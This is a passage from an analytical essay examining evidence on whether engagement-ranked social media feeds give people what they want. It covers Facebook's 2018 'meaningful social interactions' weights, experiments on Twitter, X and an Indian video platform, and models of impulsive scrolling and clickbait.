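| Walking, 91 students | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Walking, 100 students (those asked to check the count) | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Reading, 310 students (those given no description of reading) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Reading, 236 online participants | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
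| Reading, 66 students | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Etkin argues that a count makes a pastime feel like work. In the larger student reading experiment, some participants were first told in a text that reading is useful and educational. They enjoyed reading less than the others even without a page count, and adding one did not reduce their enjoyment further. Distraction does not seem to be the cause, since memorising an eight-digit number while reading did not have the same effect as a count. People also lost interest once the count was removed. In a final two minutes without it, online participants who had seen a count read 3.8 pages, while those who had not read 4.2.

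These effects are substantial for research on feeds, but the evidence is weaker than six results in a row might suggest. Most of the groups were small, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. The fall in enjoyment narrowly missed that threshold in the colouring experiment (6.2 per cent) and the online one (5.7 per cent). In the last experiment, 9 of the 33 students who could see a count chose to keep reading, compared with 16 of the 33 who couldn't see one. Etkin reports this difference as significant, at 4.1 per cent, but a standard chi-squared test of those numbers gives about 8 per cent.

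The step counts are also odd, because students who could read their pedometers typically recorded more than twice as many steps as those whose pedometers the researchers had taped shut. Few people double their walking because they can see a number, so some students may have left the sealed device on a desk, although nearly all reported wearing it all day. This possibility casts doubt on how much further people walked, but not directly on how much they enjoyed it.

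In two later online experiments with 331 people, reported in *Living by the numbers*, tracking raised participants' expected motivation to get fit or reduce their carbon footprint. Such expectations can be wrong, as when Etkin's participants wrongly predicted that a step count would make walking more enjoyable. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) used surveys, experiments and field data covering 8,101 people, and found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important, within their control and not too private. People therefore choose what to count partly by what they already value. These preferences could also lead them to log the steps from a walk with a friend but nothing about the private side of the friendship.

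### Reasons to adopt a score

Many people knowingly adopt a score as a goal because it helps them do what they already want to do. Someone who wants to get fitter cannot tell within a few days whether they are succeeding, but they can tell whether they have walked 8,000 steps a day. Etkin found that the loss of enjoyment caused by measurement may disappear when people have a target. In an additional study of 300 people, a page count reduced enjoyment among those who were just reading. It slightly raised enjoyment among those trying to read as many pages as possible, but the increase was not statistically significant.

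Some organisations encourage substitution deliberately. In a field study of 27 executives and mid-level managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives designed dashboards to focus the managers below them on the measures. Managers who thought the measures matched the strategy also believed they and their organisations performed better. Those are the managers' own judgements, but a busy manager with a well-chosen measure may do better than one who tries to keep the whole strategy in mind.

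Numbers can also expose favouritism, because a university that has claimed for years to hire fairly cannot easily explain away a count of whom it has hired. Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalised example from his own university, where humanities staff agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to add creativity, but nobody could track it. He accepts that shared targets are worth their drawbacks for purposes such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, but objects to their spread into areas of life where people gain little by all wanting the same thing.

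### Telling capture from ordinary motivation

A fall in enjoyment doesn't reliably show value capture. The readers in Etkin's study enjoyed reading less when they had a count but no target, which suggests that they had not made the count their goal. Nguyen points out that people whose values have been captured can be energetic and wholehearted. An increase in activity isn't a reliable sign either, because likes might encourage people to post more without changing what they want from posting.

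Researchers could learn more by recording what people hope to get from posting, then showing like counts to a random half of them for several months and hiding the counts from the rest. Afterwards, each participant could choose in private between publishing a post likely to please many strangers and one likely to help a friend. The researchers could also tell participants that bots had supplied most of the likes. People who had used likes as a rough guide to what readers valued should then lose interest in them, while people who wanted the number itself might keep trying to raise it.

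Because of application capture, the researchers would also need to ask about particular cases. They could have both groups rate unfamiliar posts with the like counts hidden. If the group that had lived with like counts gave higher ratings to the kind of post that collects likes, and lower ratings to the kind that served the aims they had described at the start, that would be evidence of capture. If they had only posted more often, and still judged posts by their original aims, ordinary motivation would be enough to explain it.

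## Do people want what engagement-ranked feeds give them?

The main defence of engagement-based ranking is that people use ranked feeds more than the alternatives. Anyone can close an app and spend the time on other apps, books or friends, so ten extra minutes of use suggest that the feed has improved. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment on a video platform, estimates that drastic changes, such as deactivating Facebook or switching to a chronological feed, reduce use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. A US court has accepted a similar argument, that Meta gave its customers what they want.

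People give up nothing by saying what they want in a survey, and economists call such statements cheap talk. On this view, someone who tells a pollster that they want serious journalism and then spends the evening watching football clips has shown that they prefer football clips.

A better service can lead people to use it for longer. In a Netflix experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), improved recommendations led people to watch more, and the increase lasted throughout the experiment. The improved system replaced some very popular titles with less famous ones that suited each viewer better, so people were more likely to find something they wanted to play. But choosing a film is fairly deliberate. In a feed, the next item arrives by itself, so it is less clear that each extra minute reflects a decision to stay.

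### When the user is in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the user of a feed to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants a refill, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A platform that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistake, because it has data on what people consume but little on what they would have preferred.

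In the model, a person with a reflective side and an impulsive side scrolls through items one at a time. The reflective side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it is still interested with probability q. Spending the time on something else would be worth W per item. The impulsive side reacts faster. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

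A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the person gains v − W from each item. In the second, the person has had enough but keeps scrolling until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

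Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces its value to the user, and the platform's logs record only the length. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

If a team raised p from 0 to 0.8, sessions would grow by 40 per cent, to 14 items, but their value to the user would fall by 40 per cent. If the team instead left p at zero and made the content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, sessions would also grow to 14 items, but their value would rise to 14. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes.

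The last row of the table shows what happens if the team raises p too far. The user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, and it knows roughly how much time the impulsive side will waste. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit is no longer worth it, and the average session drops from nearly 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who suddenly delete an account they had used heavily. The team would have seen its best engagement figures for these users just before they left.

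Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The value to the user then rises to a peak of 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and a session lasts about 12 items. After that, the extra scrolling takes away more value than the better content adds, and the value falls to zero as sessions approach 30 items. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to value only up to the peak.

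In the model, the reflective side's preferences count as the person's real ones. That is a judgement that could be wrong, because someone who regrets a lazy evening may have enjoyed it and only feel guilty afterwards. The reflective side also decides when to open the app in the model. If that were true, return visits would be good evidence that a service was worth something to its users, even though session length would not be. But people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, so return visits aren't clear evidence either.

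### What Twitter users thought of each post

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared an algorithm's choices with people's own judgements. The study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the first ten from a chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds, shown in random order. They could take part up to four times and completed 1,730 sessions.

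For every tweet, participants judged which emotions its author expressed, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and how it affected their view of each side. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones.

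| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
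| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The algorithm added to the anger and hostility that people were already getting from the accounts they had chosen to follow. Participants saw anger in 52 per cent of the political tweets in the chronological feed and 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose. They saw hostility to the other side in 38 per cent and 46 per cent, respectively.

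Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a tweet from the middle of the ratings to about the 52nd percentile. Milli and colleagues point out that this preference is small compared with the algorithm's large effect on how long people stay. Among political tweets, participants liked the algorithm's selections less, by enough to move a tweet from the middle to about the 43rd percentile. The algorithm's slight overall lead therefore probably came from non-political tweets.

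The participants were younger than Americans in general and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, against 41 per cent in a national survey). They rated only the top of each feed, and they judged each tweet separately. A person might dislike an angry tweet from a political opponent but still want a few in their feed, to know what the other side was saying. In the algorithm's feed, 16 per cent of political tweets came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed.

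### Replying to posts that clash with one's values

An algorithm may select unwanted posts because it treats an argument as a sign of interest. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, security, pleasure and caring for others. A browser extension then collected posts from the accounts they followed and from "For You", X's ranked feed, and an AI model labelled the values in each post. The researchers compared the two feeds to work out which values the ranking made more prominent for each person.

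Posts from followed accounts tended to match the person's stated values, but the ranking was more likely to promote a post if it clashed with them. In general, it promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The mismatch affected supporters of both parties but was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, three of the researchers wrote in an article that Stuff republished.

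The researchers also recorded what participants did on X over the following 24 hours. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that slightly clashed with their values. But *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) notes that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the result when it says the study shows that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

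But a reply has ten times the weight of a like in X's 2026 code. If all the other interactions had been likes, replies would have supplied about 42 per cent of the weighted total. This is a rough illustration, because the 2024 weights may have been different and the formula uses predicted actions rather than past ones. Still, it shows how someone who likes thirty posts they agree with and argues with two could end up with a feed full of arguments.

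Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm learns from their replies to show them more such posts. Their study was observational, so it cannot confirm that replies cause the mismatch. Petrova also reports that the most popular posts on X as a whole tended to fit Republican values better, which could explain part of the difference between the parties. A ranking that favoured popular posts would clash more with Democrats' values even if no Democrat ever replied to anything. X could test the two explanations by reducing the weight of replies for a random group of users.

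People may also want to see posts that clash with their values. A conservationist, for example, may badly want to know about a politician's plan to drill for oil in a national park. Milli and colleagues' ratings are more direct evidence of what people want, but they agree with the X study's findings only for political posts.

### Switching off personalisation in India

If people want hostile content, they should go looking for it when the algorithm stops supplying it. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2024), Kalra tested this on a TikTok-like Indian platform with nearly 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of one million randomly chosen users with random posts, while four million others kept the usual algorithm. (The 2025 version of the paper gives a total of 8 million users.) Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attacked India's Muslim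 minority, and used a Google tool to identify them.

In the first month, people with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform than the control group, or about five minutes less a day. They saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts and shared 20 per cent fewer, so they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra puts this increase at 18 per cent, although the average falls in viewing and sharing imply a figure closer to 10 per cent.

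Most of these changes came from the people who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment. Some searched for the kind of post their feed no longer showed them, and in a later survey this group reported spending more time on other platforms. In Kalra's model of users' behaviour, a 1 per cent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent. This suggests that what people share depends mainly on their existing tastes.

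This is good evidence that some people want hateful content enough to seek it out, but it does not show that the algorithm was only meeting demand. The heaviest viewers of toxic posts shared 34 per cent fewer of them once their feeds became random, partly because they used the platform less. The average user also did not find replacements on the platform for all the toxic posts that disappeared. A month-long experiment cannot show where these tastes came from, and some users may have acquired them during years of personalised recommendations.

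The 35 per cent fall in use is also a weaker argument for engagement-based ranking than it appears. A random feed ignores what a person likes, so a cricket fan may have to scroll past devotional songs and romantic verse to find any cricket. People's dislike of such a feed shows that they value personalisation, but they might value a feed personalised in another way just as much, such as one based on what they say they want to see.

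### How far to trust what people say

When asked, more Americans choose a chronological feed than an algorithmic one, by 46 to 26 per cent in YouGov's poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, which Sky TG24's *Feed social* covered in late August 2026. The heaviest users preferred the algorithmic feed, by 44 to 38 per cent.

People who like ranked feeds may use them more. Sky TG24 suggests that heavy users may also adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it, and notes a strong link with age, which could explain some of the pattern. Whatever the cause, a platform that maximises total time gives heavy users extra influence. Someone who scrolls for four hours a day counts eight times as much as someone who scrolls for half an hour, so a feed could disappoint most of a service's users even if those who like it account for most of the time spent there.

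The objection that stated preferences are unreliable applies most strongly to polls like this one, because respondents do not have to live with the feed they choose and may not realise that a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked about each kind of feed separately, 76 per cent of Americans called chronological order a good idea and 48 per cent said the same of ordering by algorithm. At least 24 per cent must therefore have approved of both, and their preference between the two may be mild.

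Ratings of individual posts are harder to dismiss, because people are judging something they have just read. They might still mark down angry posts to look civil, but the participants in the Twitter study do not seem to have tried very hard to do so. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by these ratings, readers saw less hostility towards their own side but no less towards the other, whereas people trying to appear fair-minded would have marked down both.

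In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking people to choose news for someone else. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant put together a feed for an imaginary person. These feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Choosing for another person removes one reason to flatter oneself, but it may introduce a different bias, since people may choose better news for others than they would read themselves.

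The researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is. But only four of the 38 people who passed the other recruitment checks showed no gap, which hints that it may be common.

Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of what people want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a campaign changed at most one in every 400 videos that people saw. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 per cent and use at night by nearly 15 per cent. If such a small change to a feed can keep people up later, the time they spend on it depends a good deal on what it happens to contain that week, which makes it a weaker measure of how long they wanted to spend.

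### Preferences that people pay for

What people say they want is more credible when they have to back it with money or give up some of their own freedom. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested preferences in both ways in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks. These participants continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

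Other participants received a tool that let them limit their own future screen time. They were not paid to use it, but their screen time fell by about 16 per cent. Someone who is happy with how much they scroll has no reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

That estimate depends on the model, but people chose to set limits, just as they chose to scroll. Anyone who trusts choices over survey answers therefore has to explain why the same people did both. One explanation is that they scroll on impulse and, on reflection, set limits to restrain themselves. The estimate also implies that most social media use does not come from poor self-control.

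People may also keep using a platform because everyone around them does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students, using real payments to encourage honest answers. Economists usually value a free service by asking how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, the students gained from both platforms. In the 2023 working paper, the average student wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram.

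The researchers then asked students about a situation in which others at their university would deactivate too. The average student was willing to pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram, even though it meant losing their own account. The usual measure counts not being left out as a benefit of Instagram, although non-users are left out because Instagram is popular. After correcting for this, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the platforms made students worse off on balance.

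They call this situation a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the product not to exist. *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution, describes people as feeling compelled to use social media. A student can't choose a world without Instagram by deleting their own account, so staying shows only that they prefer being on Instagram to being left out of it.

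College students probably feel this pressure more than most people because much of their social life involves the same few hundred classmates. Their willingness to pay is a reason not to treat heavy use as approval, but it concerns whole platforms rather than how feeds are ranked.

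## How do people change what they post and click when it is scored?

Whether people like their feeds depends partly on what other people choose to write. Most writers can see how many likes and comments their earlier posts got, and professionals study these numbers closely. If a company changes what its ranking favours, some writers will adapt, others may give up, and readers may start clicking to influence what they see next. The most detailed account of writers adapting comes from Facebook, which changed its News Feed in 2018 with the stated aim of bringing friends and families closer.

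### Thirty points for a comment

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. People had also been writing fewer personal updates for years, such as a paragraph and photo about their dog's death. In 2020 a data scientist wrote that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents. Staff suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem, and feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

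In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. The company measured its success by a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to each action:

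| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, a quarrel with 20 long comments would earn as many points as a wedding photograph with 600 likes.

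By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

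In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

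Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but ended up using them because they worked. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

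These documents are good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what they did. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object, and a party that runs vicious posts may prefer to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and Hagey and Horwitz report no count of posts to confirm it. In the one outside measurement they cite, the security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made Spanish politics angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

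Facebook's own data scientists had access to the logs and no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's faults. They concluded that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that weighting reshares heavily was amplifying angry voices. Those findings are about which posts spread, and for evidence that writers had changed their posts, the scientists relied heavily on what publishers and political parties told them. Still, several parties in different countries described making the same change, and some admitted to conduct they thought was bad for democracy. At least some were probably gaming the ranking on purpose, which is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

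### Facebook revises the weights

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. The team later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Reducing this boost cut the spread of false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health information.

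Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending the change to other subjects to make the feed less harmful. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun two years earlier as a proxy for healthier relationships.

Facebook did change other weights. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company had cut the value of the "Angry" reaction to zero in September 2020. According to the Post, Facebook's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and were no less active. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

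Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, defended the company by saying that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that it employed a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's point is fair, but parties could have posted more attacks because of the ranking even if the ranking had no measurable effect on how divided the country was.

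### Measurements from outside the company

In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) compared engagement with the Facebook pages of local American parties. Users shared local Republican parties' posts about 1.7 million times in the first half of 2019, twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The Democratic parties had posted more often. The gap in shares opened in autumn 2018 and did not appear on Twitter.

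Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reports that Meta called the conclusion "implausible". The company argued that the 2018 change had reduced public content such as party posts, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election. The comparison with Twitter weakens the second argument, since Twitter's users faced the same election, though they may have reacted to it differently. But the gap opened several months after Facebook announced the change, and Reuning and colleagues could not inspect the algorithm. Their study measured how audiences responded to the parties, so it also cannot confirm that parties became more negative.

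*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) addresses the question more directly by examining what pages published. The researchers collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, took a 10 per cent sample, and downloaded 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. They used an AI model to label the political posts. For each ranking change, they fitted a statistical model to data from before the change, forecast what would have happened without it, and compared the forecast with the actual posts.

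In the year after the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5 per cent higher than forecast, and by the fourth year it was 22.1 per cent higher. The number of political posts differed from the forecast by less than 1 per cent, so pages must have published fewer non-political posts than forecast. If 18 per cent of posts would otherwise have been political, roughly the average in the study, pages published about 16 per cent fewer non-political posts than forecast in the first year.

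Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. However, their data include everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. A more natural reading is that pages about recipes, pets or films posted less, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their posts. On this reading, politics became a larger share of all posts without any increase in political posting. The study did not track whether the political posts became harsher.

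The timing is also uncertain. Facebook had made an earlier change in June 2016 to favour friends and family, and the study finds that the political share rose significantly only after two years, when the 2018 change was already in force. The researchers warn that the effects of different changes may overlap with each other and with events such as elections, and they treat their results as better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its exact size.

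The choice of weights also affects which kind of hostile post scores higher. *Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026) examined 13 years of engagement with 1,493 partisan American pages. Uncivil posts tended to get more engagement of several kinds, while negative posts drew more "Angry" reactions but fewer likes and shares. Under the 2018 weights, and ignoring the lost shares, a negative post would gain points overall if it drew one extra "Angry" reaction for every four likes it lost. After Facebook cut the value of "Angry" to zero, the same post would lose points. Uncivil posts would have kept more of their advantage because it did not depend on "Angry" reactions alone.

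### Learning from likes

Party strategists study engagement figures to plan their next posts. Other people may adapt without planning to, through reinforcement, which means repeating an action more often after it is rewarded. For example, someone who usually posts about gardening might write one furious message about a parking fine and get five times their usual number of likes. The next time something annoys them, they may be a little quicker to post about it.

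In 2021 William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users, using software trained to recognise moral outrage. When people's outraged tweets earned more likes and shares than usual, they tended to express more outrage the next day. Doubling the feedback predicted an increase of only 2 to 3 per cent, which could add up only if outrage kept earning extra likes. A two-day scandal could also produce both the likes and the next day's outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when those posts brought more likes. On Twitter itself, people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, but feedback changed their behaviour less, perhaps because they already knew what their friends expected.

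Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and specialist forums, and found that people waited less time before posting again when their recent posts had earned more likes. Laboratory animals similarly press a lever faster when rewards have been frequent, because they then miss more rewards by pausing. The researchers also ran an experiment with 176 people on an imitation of Instagram, in which changing the number of likes changed how quickly people posted.

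### Boosting 1.6 million people on Twitter

A much larger experiment tested whether extra attention makes people post more on a real platform. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed 4.9 million Twitter users who had posted at least once during two weeks in September 2021. Twitter chose a third of them at random and, without telling them, multiplied the ranking scores of all their tweets by 16 so that other people saw the tweets more often. The researchers then recorded what both groups did in the following two weeks.

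| Average over the following two weeks | Control group | Increase in boosted group | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Likes given | 145.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Likes, retweets and replies given | 193.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

These increases are very small compared with the rise in average attention, but a typical boosted user had little extra attention to respond to. During the boost, users in the control group received an average of 269 likes, retweets and replies, and boosted users received 724. Most of that difference came from a few popular accounts, and the median was 8 in both groups.

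Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated how one extra response (a like, retweet or reply) affected different Twitter users. On average, it led them to spend 8 more seconds on Twitter and write 0.04 more tweets, or about one extra tweet for every 24 responses. The median user would need over 100 responses to write one more tweet. For every ten responses they received, users also gave about one more to somebody else.

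The top 1 per cent of users reacted far more strongly, spending an estimated 2.4 extra minutes on Twitter for each response they received. These users had older accounts and more followers than everyone else but visited on fewer days. The paper describes them as long-standing users who have drifted away and might return if they got more attention. The users who wrote more after receiving attention tended not to be the ones who gave more likes. Those who gave more likes were mostly less active users.

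That description of the top group may be misleading. In the published model, having an account in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes to a user's estimated response, about three times as much as any other country or level of use. Since the cut-off for the top 1 per cent is 2.12 minutes, most of that group are probably Mexican, and their older accounts and larger followings could simply be typical of Mexican users. The paper does not explain why Mexicans should care so much more about likes, and the cause might be a local event or a chance pattern in the data. Choosing the highest estimates also tends to select the largest errors, so 2.4 minutes may be too high.

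The average results do not depend on this group, and they support the idea that attention encourages people to post. But Twitter boosted everything a person wrote, so the experiment cannot show whether people post more of whatever gets the most attention. A platform could test this by boosting only certain posts, such as a random half of each person's jokes, and checking whether the person started posting more jokes. Boosted users may also have gained followers, which could have encouraged them to post even without the extra likes.

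Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that platforms use their method to choose whom to encourage. They calculate that giving one extra response to each of the most responsive 1 per cent of users would add about 115,000 minutes of use, nearly 19 times as much as giving one to each of the least active 1 per cent. A platform that did this would distribute attention according to how well that attention kept people on the site. Readers would then see some posts because their writers needed encouragement.

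### Who keeps posting

The supply of posts can change even if no individual writes differently. Suppose a platform has 900 calm posters and 100 angry ones, and its ranking gives the angry ones more attention. Each month 4 per cent of the calm posters stop posting, but only 2 per cent of the angry ones do. After two years, 338 calm posters and 62 angry ones remain, and the angry share has risen from 10 to about 15 per cent. A researcher who followed only the people who stayed would find no change in their behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the ranking had no effect.

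Some publishers pulled away from Facebook. Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the change finally convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic. Figures from Zaman and colleagues imply a fall in non-political posts, which would fit the same pattern, though the fall could come from pages closing or from surviving pages posting less.

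Creators who stay also have to decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into clickbait. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), by Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, models this choice. In the model, both raise engagement, but clickbait annoys readers, who leave if a post isn't worth the annoyance. Creators who use more clickbait therefore have to provide more quality to keep their readers. The model predicts that the two will tend to appear together, and the researchers found this correlation in Twitter data.

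In this model, making clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people read. Suppose readers will put up with 4 units of bait only if they also get 4 units of quality. If creators cut the bait to 1 unit, they can cut quality to 1 as well and keep the same readers. Those readers are no worse off, because they endure less bait, but they do not get the better posts the platform may have hoped for. Engagement-based ranking can also leave readers worse off than random recommendations would, because random recommendations give creators no reason to use bait.

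Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers should treat engagement-based ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages and people learn what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. Experiments on individual feeds miss this system-wide effect, so it could exist even if those experiments show no change in people's beliefs.

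That reasoning is sound, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because Clementson would expect such an experiment to find no effect, and it would also find none if ranking did nothing. The case has to rest on evidence about posts and the people who write them. There is reasonable evidence that engagement favours certain messages and that people respond to feedback, although the measured responses are small. The change in what Facebook pages published after 2018 is the best sign that such responses can alter the whole supply of posts. None of these studies measured whether the supply of false claims grew, which is Clementson's main concern.

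Pages may keep posting much the same content when ranking stops rewarding it. Facebook began to demote political content in February 2021, and Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that news lost visibility over the following years. Yet Zaman and colleagues estimate that the number of political posts on the pages they studied fell by only about half a per cent, with no significant change in their share of all posts. News outlets and campaigners have other reasons to publish, and posting the same article to Facebook takes them little effort. Attention may matter more to hobbyists, such as someone who runs a page about birds.

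A better test would change the ranking for everyone in one country or language and compare posts there with posts from a similar place where the ranking stayed the same. Facebook may already have suitable data. By April 2020 it was reducing the downstream boost in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before doing so elsewhere. But both countries later had violent conflicts, so it would be difficult to find a fair comparison.

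### Clicking to steer the feed

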